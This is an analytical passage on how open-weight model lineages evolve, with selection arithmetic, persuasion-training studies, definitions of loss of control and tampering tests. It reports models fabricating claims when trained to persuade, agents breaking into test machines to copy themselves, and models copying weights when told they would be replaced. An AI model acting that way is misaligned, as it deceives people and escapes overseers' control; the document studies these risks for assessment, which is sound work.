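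Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. Boudry thinks this will probably lead to a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. One reader of the essay added that feral dogs keep much of the friendliness that people bred into their ancestors. Open-weight models may not keep their trained behavior in the same way, because anyone can cheaply train the refusals out of a copy.

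#### The reply of July 2026

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded on 2 July to Boudry's shorter commentary in *PNAS*. They begin with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They then argue that regulators should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, which the declaration doesn't require. The declaration also leaves open whether restricting open weights would be a cost-effective measure.

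The reply's strongest point is that breeding can fail even when people control it. Evaluators have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour ("phenotypic" testing, in the reply's terms), and rare catastrophic failures may never appear in a test. A breeder can therefore choose carefully and still spread a hidden fault. This applies to M whichever side is right about ecology, because most of M's selectors see only a few answers and a price.

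The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. The reply does not address Boudry's argument that breeders are still breeders when there are many of them.

Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing in the open without human control would be dangerous. They disagree about how near that is, and neither offers a way to measure it. Rana and Singh criticized this omission in a letter to *PNAS* a week later, arguing that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem can't guide regulators until someone turns it into thresholds.

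### Testing both sides with a formula

A simple formula helps to show where the two sides talk past each other:

p' = p · w / w̄

Here p is a variant's current share of all copies, w is its copying rate, w̄ is the average copying rate across all variants, weighted by their shares, and p' is the variant's share in the next round. A variant's share grows if its copying rate is above average and shrinks if it is below.

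Suppose M's users choose between a safeguarded variant and an uncensored one, and three groups make all the decisions about copying. The numbers are illustrative.

| Group | Share of copying choices | Rate for the safeguarded variant | Rate for the uncensored variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 70% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Hobbyists | 20% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Small application builders | 10% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

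Each variant's overall rate is the average across the groups:

safeguarded: 0.7 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.07

uncensored: 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.12

If the uncensored variant starts with 1% of copies, w̄ is 0.99 × 1.07 + 0.01 × 1.12 = 1.0705, and the variant's share after one round is 0.01 × 1.12 / 1.0705, or about 1.05%. The ratio of uncensored to safeguarded copies grows by a factor of 1.12 / 1.07, or about 1.047, in every round. Going from 1:99 to 1:1 therefore takes ln 99 / ln(1.12 / 1.07), or about 101 rounds.

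This result supports *Evolvable AI* in one respect, which is that nobody chose the outcome for the family as a whole. The groups that make 70% of the choices prefer the safeguarded variant, but it still loses because the hobbyists' preference is much stronger than the businesses'.

If the hobbyists' rate for the uncensored variant falls from 1.5 to 1.2, perhaps because the safeguarded one has stopped refusing harmless requests, the uncensored variant's average drops to 1.06, just below the safeguarded variant's 1.07. Its share of copies then shrinks to about 0.4% after 100 rounds. The same decline begins whenever the hobbyists' rate is below 1.25. This supports Boudry, since people's preferences still determine which variant gains share, and a modest change in one group reverses the result.

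Boudry's argument from diversity also requires that people with different tastes use different sources. In the first calculation, all three groups copied from one shared pool, so each group's choices affected what the others found there. If each group keeps its own pool, the safeguarded variant takes over among businesses and the uncensored one among the other two groups. The uncensored variant passes half of the hobbyists' pool after 12 rounds and half of the application builders' after 26. If the groups' sizes don't change, both variants persist, with shares approaching 70% and 30%. Most exchange of open weights happens on Hugging Face, so a shared pool is the more realistic assumption, although companies with their own approved lists may form separate pools.

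#### How fast selection works

The formula does not specify how long a round lasts. If M's users choose again every month, 101 rounds take more than eight years, and M will probably be obsolete long before then. If they choose every week, 101 rounds take about two years. The uncensored variant would need a copying rate 47% higher than the safeguarded variant's to go from 1% to half in twelve monthly rounds.

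A new release with its safeguards intact can reset the shares, so weak preferences within one model family may matter less than the moment when everyone moves to a new base model. Templates are an exception because people often carry them over to the next model unchanged, so selection on them can outlast any single model.

An assessor can estimate the ratio of copying rates from two months of records. In the invented figures for M's family, uncensored variants had 120,000 of a million downloads. If they have 130,000 of 1,020,000 the following month, the ratio of uncensored to other downloads has risen from 120:880 to 130:890, a factor of about 1.07. If the ratio kept growing by that factor each month, uncensored variants would reach half of all downloads after another 28 months. Two months are too few for a forecast, and one popular upload could produce the same rise, so the assessor should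 repeat the calculation as new data arrive.

#### When safeguards disappear by accident

So far every copy has been a perfect one. Suppose instead that 0.5% of the copies people make of the safeguarded variant lose their refusals by accident in each round, for example during fine-tuning. Keep the hobbyists' lower rate, so that selectors on average slightly prefer the safeguarded variant, and assume that people copy the accidental versions at the same rate as the uncensored one. At equilibrium, the share without refusals is

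loss rate × safeguarded rate / (safeguarded rate − uncensored rate)

= 0.005 × 1.07 / (1.07 − 1.06) = 0.535

Copies without refusals rise from 1% to about 29% after 100 rounds and eventually level off at 53.5%, although selectors slightly disfavour them. If the accidental loss rate were 0.1%, they would level off at about 11%.

The real loss rate is unknown and could be much higher than 0.5% among fine-tunes, or close to zero among good quantized copies. Both sides of the dispute concentrate on who selects, but the example shows that a family can lose its safeguards because makers damage them faster than selectors reject the damaged copies. Boudry's breeders would still be choosing every copy, but they would have control over refusals only if they checked for them.

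### Experiments on competition for approval

Selectors can also favour a harmful trait without wanting it, if the trait helps a model do something they do want. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training models to win over an audience.

The experiment used two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods on Amazon, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each training item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different life stories, who each said what they thought and picked one version.

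El and Zou then trained an adapter in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned only from the versions that the majority preferred. In the text-feedback method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the test messages for harmful content, and the table shows the percentage it flagged.

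| Task and type of harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
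| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death count from at least 78 to 80.

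The trained models also became more persuasive. When the audience compared messages from a trained model and its original, the trained model won up to 57.5% of the time. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That test covered only one model and one task, and it measured what people would rather buy, so it doesn't show whether false claims persuaded them.

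The paper's headline percentages need careful reading. The most striking one, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning gave Llama the 6.3% gain, with a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, while text feedback gave it a gain of 5.9 points, with the 14.0% rise. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales and still misrepresented products more often, so success with the audience can't fully explain the increase in misrepresentation.

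A second simulated audience, defined by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories, gave mixed results. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. El and Zou suggest that real users might also punish fabrications because, unlike the simulated audience, they can look things up.

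#### A follow-up with checkable evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, chose a setting in which fabrications are easier to identify. They turned 1,221 historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game. One model acted as prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another acted as a juror who gave a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising that probability, with a small reward for the format of its answers.

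With a stubborn juror who began at 10%, Qwen3-4B raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. For Qwen3-8B, the average rise went from 37 to 86 points. Made-up claims increased from about one per game to more than six. The models also made up more claims when they tried to persuade a home buyer or give nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't trained on.

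Wei and colleagues then analysed 8,800 games to see which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with larger changes in belief. The strongest included misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change belief, as well as some acceptable strategies, such as logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable strategies, so training could favour whichever was easiest to learn. The models weren't always lying deliberately. As training went on, their fabrications became more obvious, but the models became worse at recognising them.

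The harm could be reduced, and the best balance between persuasion and honesty came from telling the model which strategies were acceptable, fine-tuning it on a few clean examples and penalising bad strategies. Training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself. These results depend on an AI juror. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also judged which strategies the prosecutor had used, so any weaknesses in it could affect both sets of judgments.

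Both experiments are breeder scenarios, because the researchers chose the reward and could change it, and no model reproduced without them. The experiments support the reply by Müller and colleagues that controlled breeding can go wrong, but they offer no evidence of an ecosystem. The researchers selected among messages and trained one model on the winners, whereas people choosing among M's variants select whole models. An application builder could combine the two kinds of selection by fine-tuning M on the messages that get the most sales and uploading the result, which other sellers would then copy for its sales record.

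A developer who knows about the penalties can use them, but publishing M lets other makers leave them out. A variant trained without penalties may be more persuasive, and selectors who see only sales figures would then copy it more often. Providers of closed models can refuse such training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job, though no comparable restriction applied to the sales or social media tasks.

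#### Traits that no task rewards

Theoretical work suggests that a trait can also disappear because it brings little reward. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) proves that a language model can reach the lowest possible training loss only if it preserves the distinctions its training tasks require. Under added pressure to stay simple, the model loses the least helpful distinctions first. A model that is perfect for its training tasks can then fail when its users need finer distinctions. Selection between models can restore a lost distinction only if a later task rewards it.

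Dalla Riva's experiments used tiny models and translations of three books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, so they test the theory but don't predict how a model like M would behave. The mechanism is still plausible for M's family. If companies judge an invoice agent only by how much money it recovers, their choices do nothing to preserve the difference between a firm reminder and an unlawful threat.

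### Signs of a move to uncontrolled evolution

M's family is between breeding and uncontrolled evolution. People choose each copy by their own criteria, as breeders do, but no person or organisation controls reproduction across the family. The assessor should record this as selection by people without overall control. Such selection can already spread a dangerous flaw, but it can still respond to changes in defaults, rankings, laws and people's preferences. It would respond less if the family moved to uncontrolled evolution.

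Rana and Singh propose checking five properties of an agent system: whether it can copy itself; whether prompts, memories, adapters or code persist from one version to the next; whether something produces variation; whether rewards or markets favour some versions; and whether the system can reach browsers, cloud services or other outside resources. M's family and its templates have the last four whenever someone connects an agent to the internet. The ability to self-copy separates M's present situation from an ecosystem, so it deserves the closest watch.

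The limits Rana and Singh propose include barring agents from deploying themselves without supervision and from buying cloud computing autonomously. They also want developers to be able to revoke agent variants, which a developer of open weights can't do. The limits are yes-or-no rules, with no figures for how much variation or persistence is too much.

The table turns the dispute into things that an assessor could look for.

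| What to observe | Consistent with breeding | Sign of uncontrolled evolution |
|---|---|---|
| How new copies start | Someone downloads, installs or uploads them | The number of running copies grows although nobody is starting them |
| Who supplies the computing power | A known user or company pays | Agents obtain it through accounts that nobody authorised |
| Where changes come from | Makers choose data, merges or edits | Agents change their own weights or templates and pass the changes on to new copies |
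| What happens when people lose interest | The variant's share falls | The variant keeps spreading |
| What happens after a removal | People deliberately upload it again | Surviving copies are harder to find or stop, and nobody designed them that way |

Any one sign of uncontrolled evolution can mislead. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code, but under researchers' control. Users re-uploaded banned Civitai models to Hugging Face, which shows that a removal can fail even when people do all the copying. Similar traits in unrelated lineages are also weak evidence, because many makers may want the same thing. The case for uncontrolled evolution becomes strong when copies start without people, pass on their changes and keep spreading after people stop choosing them.

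An assessor can use the formula to check the fourth row of the table. With the hobbyists' rate at 1.2 and no accidental losses, the uncensored variant's rate is 1.06 against 1.07, so its share should slowly fall. If it also copies itself onto unsecured machines often enough to add 0.02 to its rate, the rate becomes 1.08 and its share grows, although no group's preferences have changed. An assessor who finds growth that people's choices can't explain should first look for selectors missing from the record, such as private companies and automated downloads. If those don't account for the growth, the assessor should examine running copies to find out what started them.

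## Deciding what counts as unsafe behaviour

Once the assessor knows which traits are spreading through Model M's family, they have to decide which are unsafe. For a closed model, they would naturally start with the developer's specification, which describes how the model should behave. M's developer wrote one too, but it covers only the version the developer published. Most makers of the 400 known variants wrote none, and some changed M because they disliked the developer's specification.

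The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls an AI system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. When these intentions conflict, one company decides what happens with a closed chatbot, but nobody has that role for modified versions of an open-weight model. The person who modified the model also adds another set of intentions.

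### Whose intentions count

Suppose a poison-control centre fine-tunes M to answer doctors' questions about lethal doses. This variant is unsafe by the standard of the base developer's intent, because the developer meant M to refuse such questions. The same standard can miss real problems. An invoice agent that threatens customers may not break any of the developer's rules, because the developer never thought about debt collection. The developer's specification is still a useful baseline, because it is the same for all 400 variants.

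If safety depends on the modifier's intent, the poison-control variant is safe and a variant that lost its refusals by accident is not. But a deliberately harmful variant also counts as safe, because it does what its modifier wanted. This standard is often hard to apply because many model cards include little about the modifier's aims, and a lineage may have several modifiers who wanted different things. For example, several people edited the invoice template, and none of them intended the combined result.

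The user's intent is a good standard for agents that exceed their instructions, but it doesn't rule out giving a recipe to a user who wants to poison someone. Users may also want something at the time and regret it later, as when someone talks to a companion bot until three in the morning every night. The behaviour can also affect people other than the user. The firm that runs the invoice agent may be pleased with the results even though its customers receive unlawful threats.

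Harm to third parties is the standard closest to what the public and regulators care about. By this standard, the threats are unsafe and the poison-control variant is safe, provided that only doctors use it. But it leaves out harm to users, and the assessor may learn of a harm only after it has happened. People also disagree about what counts as harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, lists disregard for fundamental rights and for legal duties separately from misalignment with human intent. That helps to separate obedience from good conduct, but legal duties differ between the many countries where copies of M run.

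The assessor can combine the standards by using them to answer different questions. Serious harm to users or others determines whether a behaviour is unsafe. The three kinds of intent then help explain how the behaviour arose and who might fix it. A maker who weakened M's refusals by accident will probably welcome a warning, but one who removed them on purpose already knows they are gone.

### From one model to a whole population

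The same weights can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another, so the assessor also has to specify what is being judged.

A single model is a fixed set of weights, so testers can measure how often it gives harmful answers under stated conditions. Anyone with the same weights and settings should get roughly the same result.

A running agent combines a model with a template, tools and permissions. If M drafts an unlawful threat in a chat window, someone can delete it, but if the invoice agent can send email without approval, the customer receives it. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of an agent's surroundings that affect the danger: how critical the systems it works with are, what resources it can reach, and what it is allowed to do. Testing the weights cannot reveal any of these.

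A lineage can become unsafe through steps that each look minor. Suppose M refuses 98% of dangerous requests in a test, and every fine-tune keeps 95% of its parent's refusals. The first child refuses 93.1%, which its maker might not notice. The tenth generation refuses

0.98 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.587

or about 59%. Real losses are less regular than this, and one careless fine-tune can do more damage than ten careful ones. The example still shows why the assessor should compare each variant with M as well as with its immediate parent.

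A population is every copy of every variant that people are running. How harmful it is depends on how much people use each variant, which can't be measured by testing a single model.

### How a family can get worse while its variants do not

Suppose that M's family has only two variants, and that both do what their makers wanted. Suppose also that over a year the makers of each variant reduce its harmful answers by a fifth, while the uncensored variant becomes more popular.

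| Variant | Share of use before | Share of use after | Harmful answers per 10,000 before | Harmful answers per 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded | 95% | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Uncensored | 5% | 20% | 50 | 40 |

The rate for the whole family is the average of the variants' rates, weighted by use:

H = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂

Here H is the family's overall rate of harmful answers, s is a variant's share of use, and h is that variant's rate of harmful answers. H rises from 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 to 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 40 = 8.64 per 10,000. The overall rate grows about 2.5 times, even though each variant's rate falls by 20%, because the more harmful variant's share of use rises from 5% to 20%.

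The change has two parts:

change in H = sum of (change in share × old rate) + sum of (new share × change in rate)

The first part, from people switching variants, is −0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 50 = 7.35. The second, from the improvements, is 0.80 × (−0.2) + 0.20 × (−10) = −2.16. Biologists use a similar split, called the Price equation, to separate the effects of selection from changes between parent and offspring. Someone who tests each variant every year measures only the second part and would report an improvement.

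Variants can also make one another more harmful. Suppose customers who owe money to several firms pay the most insistent one first. A firm that switches to a pushier template gets paid sooner at first. Once its rivals switch too, the firms get paid in the same order as before, but their customers receive several times as many messages. Each maker supplied what its buyers asked for, and a tester who examined one template would find only a slightly persistent agent. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on how agents affect one another is still limited, so nobody knows how common such effects are.

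### Five descendants of Model M

Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and count loss of control as a malfunction. The table lists loss of control separately because it needs a different response. "Social harm" means harm that builds up across many users or institutions.

| Descendant of M | Whose intent it goes against | Type of problem | Who could notice |
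|---|---|---|---|
| An uncensored variant tells a user how to hurt someone | The base developer's | Misuse | The user; later, perhaps, the victim or the police |
| A medical fine-tune answers dangerous requests because it lost its refusals by accident | The base developer's and the modifier's | Malfunction, which makes misuse easier | The maker or an outside tester, by comparing it with M |
| A merge behaves harmfully when a hidden trigger appears | Everyone's except that of whoever planted the trigger | Misuse by whoever planted it; a malfunction from the point of view of the merge's maker and users | Whoever planted it; possibly nobody else until the trigger appears |
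| A companion bot tuned for engagement keeps lonely users talking for hours | Possibly nobody's | Social harm | The app's operator, from usage records; relatives; researchers who follow many users |
| An agent copies itself to another machine unasked | The user's, and usually the modifier's and the base developer's | Malfunction; loss of control if nobody can readily stop the copies | The owner of either machine; a cloud company, from unusual activity or a bill |

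An uncensored variant of an open-weight model and a medical fine-tune of the same model might give identical answers to a dangerous request. Assessors can't tell the two apart by testing them this way, so they need to find out what each developer was trying to do. Doctors are unlikely to discover the fault in the medical fine-tune, because they rarely ask it for anything the original model would have refused.

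Whoever merged the models may have passed on the trigger without knowing, because a merged model that inherits a trigger from one parent would still do well on ordinary tests. An assessor who finds the trigger should therefore check other models derived from that parent before blaming the most recent uploader. The trigger might also have stopped working, since merging sometimes weakens traits that a parent picked up in fine-tuning.

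The companion bot is the hardest to classify, because its maker wanted engagement and its users keep coming back. Some companion apps have tens of millions of users. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on their psychological effects as early and mixed, with some studies reporting more loneliness and less social contact among frequent users. Lonely people may also be more likely to become frequent users, so those studies don't establish whether frequent use causes loneliness. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international agreement on safety research priorities, recommends real-world trials with a gradual rollout, as for medicines, and monitoring to identify vulnerable users. A company that runs a companion app can do both, but these measures aren't possible for the maker of a bot that people download and run at home.

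M's developer doesn't appear in the last column because it can't see how people use the variants.

### What "loss of control" covers

The term "loss of control" appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and the EU's code. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that policymakers are using it without a shared understanding of what it means. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes concerns ranging from an AI system quickly copying itself beyond its developer's control to people gradually losing their influence.

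Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly. One or more AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. By this definition, M's family is not out of control, because somebody runs each known copy and can switch it off.

The European Commission's code uses a broader definition: any risk that people will lose the ability to reliably steer, change or switch off a model. According to its glossary, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. That suits an open-weight family well, since it draws attention to the uncensored and popular variants. But nobody can shut down every version of M, so on a literal reading its developer caused a loss of control just by publishing it. The drafters presumably didn't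 mean this, since they describe the risk as emerging from such things as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

The glossary also defines self-exfiltration as a model transferring its own weights out of "secure storage". M's weights are on a public website, so under this definition an agent that downloads them to a second machine has replicated itself without exfiltrating anything.

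The code may not apply to M. It is for providers of the most advanced models, and EU law presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so M would have needed to train on about 56 trillion fragments to reach that threshold.

The assessor can avoid arguing over the term by answering three questions separately. The first is whether the person running a copy can stop it, and as far as anyone knows, they can. The second is whether anyone can stop all the copies, and no one has been able to since publication. The third is whether new copies start without a person starting them, and there is no sign of this in M's family. The self-copying agent in the table would change the third answer, and it would also change the first if its copies became hard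 to find or remove.

These answers don't cover what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making important decisions themselves. This could happen in a town whose banks, employers and council all depended on variants of M, even if every copy obeyed its owner.

### Rana and Singh's test for an evolutionary loop

Definitions of loss of control describe the end of a process. In a letter to *PNAS*, Rana and Singh argue that regulators should detect an earlier stage, when a system becomes able to evolve. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety checks, whose central question is "Can this system become a lineage?" One reason is that deception matters more if deceptive variants can persist, combine with others and be selected again. Their five properties together make a working evolutionary loop. The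 table shows how far an assessor could measure each property in M's family.

| Property | Examples from Rana and Singh | Can an assessor measure it in M's family? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | An agent creates new instances | Testers can measure the ability in a laboratory; only the owner of a machine can see it happen there |
| Heredity | Prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist | Yes for published files, by comparing parent and child; no for private ones |
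| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification | Largely, since makers upload many variants, though self-modification happens on private machines |
| Selection | Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, sales, survival or evasion | Partly; downloads and rankings are public, while sales and engagement records usually are not |
| Access to an environment | Browsers, cloud services, robots or a company's workflows | Partly; a template lists the tools it needs, but each user decides what to allow |

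Evasion is especially hard to measure, because a variant that avoids detection will be missing from the records an assessor uses.

Rana and Singh write about a single system, but M's family is spread over many people's machines. A fine-tuner produces the variation, the market selects among the variants, and a firm gives its agent access to email. The family can therefore have all five properties between its members even if no single deployment does. The assessor should record who or what carries out each step, because if people carry out most of them, people are still breeding the family, however many of the properties it has.

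The test also does not reliably distinguish dangerous systems from useful ones. If a company gives an agent a memory and a web browser, then keeps the settings that work best, the agent has every property in the test except autonomous replication.

The proposed limits are more concrete, but many people would have to enforce them. Cloud companies could stop agents from buying computing power by checking customers' identities. The person running an agent can confine it to an isolated environment and have someone else log its riskiest actions, or can skip both. Makers of variants can sign them so that users can check where a file came from. M's developer could test before publication whether the model accepts being shut down in unfamiliar conditions, but the result would no longer be reliable once someone retrained the model.

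Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and settings. Hugging Face's voluntary parent tags cover only a small part of this. The *Singapore Consensus* includes defining clear, usable red lines for loss of control among its research priorities, which suggests that nobody has satisfactory ones yet.

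### What tests show about self-replication

Research on self-replication covers both whether an AI system can copy itself and whether it tends to try, but most of the evidence is about ability.

In 2025 Pan and colleagues reported that an agent using Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model about the size of M, copied itself in 70% of attempts. Müller and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI systems already replicate without explicit prompting. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues point out that the agent had direct access to the machine it copied itself to. The result therefore shows that an open-weight model can install a copy of itself, but not that it can gain access to another machine on its own.

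UK AISI's *RepliBench* breaks self-replication into parts, with 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. The first results, in 2025, showed no credible threat from the five models tested, although they succeeded at many of the parts. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked 11 of the 20 groups of tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them running.

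AISI doesn't treat success on the separate tasks as proof that a model can do the whole job. An agent with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The tasks were also simplified, and a real agent would have to complete the stages in sequence without being noticed. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't do the whole job.

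#### Complete replication in a test network

In May 2026, Air and colleagues from the research group Palisade tested the whole process by telling agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine on a test network and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Whose weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
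| Claude Opus 4 (closed, May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed, February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5 (closed, August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed, March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 33% |

Stronger models have come out since, so these rates probably understate what the best current models could do. The closed models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. M's weights are available to any agent, including one that runs on a different model. In some runs, agents downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face without the researchers suggesting it.

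The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its nine successes are 19% of the runs it attempted but 7% of the total. An uncensored variant would presumably lose most of the protection that these refusals provide. Qwen3.6-27B, which is closer to M in size, refused in only 11 of 59 runs.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involvement after the first instruction. Each copy started the next. The researchers then ended the experiment.

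Each machine had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences, so the rates don't carry over to well-protected networks. The researchers had also told the agents to copy themselves. Müller and colleagues call the copying "unauthorized", which is true only in the sense that the simulated victims hadn't allowed it. Under the five-case table, somebody who gave such an instruction outside a laboratory would be committing misuse, which could become loss of control if that person then couldn't stop the copies.

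#### Whether agents try it unasked

There is less evidence about tendency. Air and colleagues cite one experiment in which more than half of the models, given the necessary access, tried to replicate under operational pressure. They also cite Meinke and colleagues (2024), who found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. Researchers designed both situations to bring out such behaviour, so the results show that it can happen without a direct order, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. The tendency could also differ between variants of M, since fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies as well as its skills.

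#### From a copy to a growing population

One successful copy doesn't make a growing population. Let n be the number of attempts that a copy makes before someone stops it, and q the chance that an attempt produces a new copy able to continue. The average number of successors per copy is

R = n × q

and the population grows only if R is above 1. In the tests where each copy had to launch the next attempt itself, two open-weight models succeeded in 3 of 48 runs, or about 6%. At that rate a copy would need to make about 16 attempts, on equally weak machines, just to replace itself. Three successes are too few for a precise estimate, but the formula shows that quick detection can stop the spread even when individual attempts sometimes succeed.

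Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because such models need so much storage and computing power. The argument is weaker for M, because Qwen3.6-27B ran on one data-centre processor in Palisade's tests and a compressed copy of M would need less. Hintze acknowledges that better hardware will weaken the argument further.

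Hintze also objects to treating this kind of copying as evolution. Exact copies of the weights don't vary, so selection has nothing to work on, and a population of them can grow but can't adapt. Tiny language models, the largest with about 1.2 million weights, did evolve in Hintze's experiments. Each model wrote out a program that trained its successor, and any errors it made in writing the program became inherited mutations. Hintze found that a full-sized model couldn't feasibly reproduce this way, for technical and economic reasons.

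The objection is sound for weights, but an agent also has a template, which includes its instructions and memory. If it rewrites either and copies the changes along with the weights, its successors inherit them with almost no extra work. An agent could also fine-tune each new copy slightly differently. Hintze discusses this route but did not test it. In Palisade's demonstration, each copy passed on the original instructions, so the experiment showed replication but not a complete evolutionary loop. Agents that revise their own templates already exist. An assessor should treat one that can also start new copies of itself as having crossed Rana and Singh's line, even if its weights never change.

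## Testing the worst variant that others could make

Once the assessor has defined unsafe behaviour, they could send Model M dangerous requests and count how many it fulfils. That count would cover only the version the developer published, and other people can retrain M, remove its refusals or connect it to better tools.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) acknowledged this limit when it assessed GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, better than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that people who host such a model can get around its safeguards however well the model resists jailbreaks. The jailbreak result is useful to a company choosing a chatbot for its website, but it can't show what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

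### Why a test of the published model gives a lower bound

Let V be the set of all variants that someone could make from M with a certain budget, including M itself, since leaving it alone costs nothing. Whatever harm score the assessor uses,

score(M) ≤ highest score in V

In tampering tests, testers look for that highest score by modifying the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, then measuring the result. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests give a lower bound on the worst case and that tampering tests give "tighter upper bounds". Tampering tests give an upper bound only if the testers are at least as skilled and well funded as the people they imitate. Otherwise, the worst variant they find gives another lower bound, though a more informative one. Testers can't try everything. For example, M's 400 known variants alone allow 79,800 different pairs for merging, and each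 pair can be merged in different proportions.

#### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski et al., 2025) measured this gap for hacking and for knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry, using Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The gap widened as models got larger.

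Simple arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose a model refuses a share r of dangerous requests and can fulfil a share k of those it attempts. It then fulfils (1 − r) × k of them overall. If someone lowers the refusal rate to r' without affecting the model's ability, then

safety gap = k × (r − r')

The table uses invented figures for two models that both refuse 95% of dangerous requests before tampering and 5% afterwards.

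| Model | Ability (k) | Fulfils with safeguards | Fulfils without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 1% | 19% | 18 points |
| Large | 60% | 3% | 57% | 54 points |

Someone who tested only the published versions would see 1% and 3% and might call both models safe. The gap also grows when a model becomes more capable at the same size, so M's moderate size is only partly reassuring. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the gap before training, when they can still change the model's size.

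### Whom to imitate

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. The last column applies their tiers to M.

| Actor | What they can do | What to test for M |
|---|---|---|
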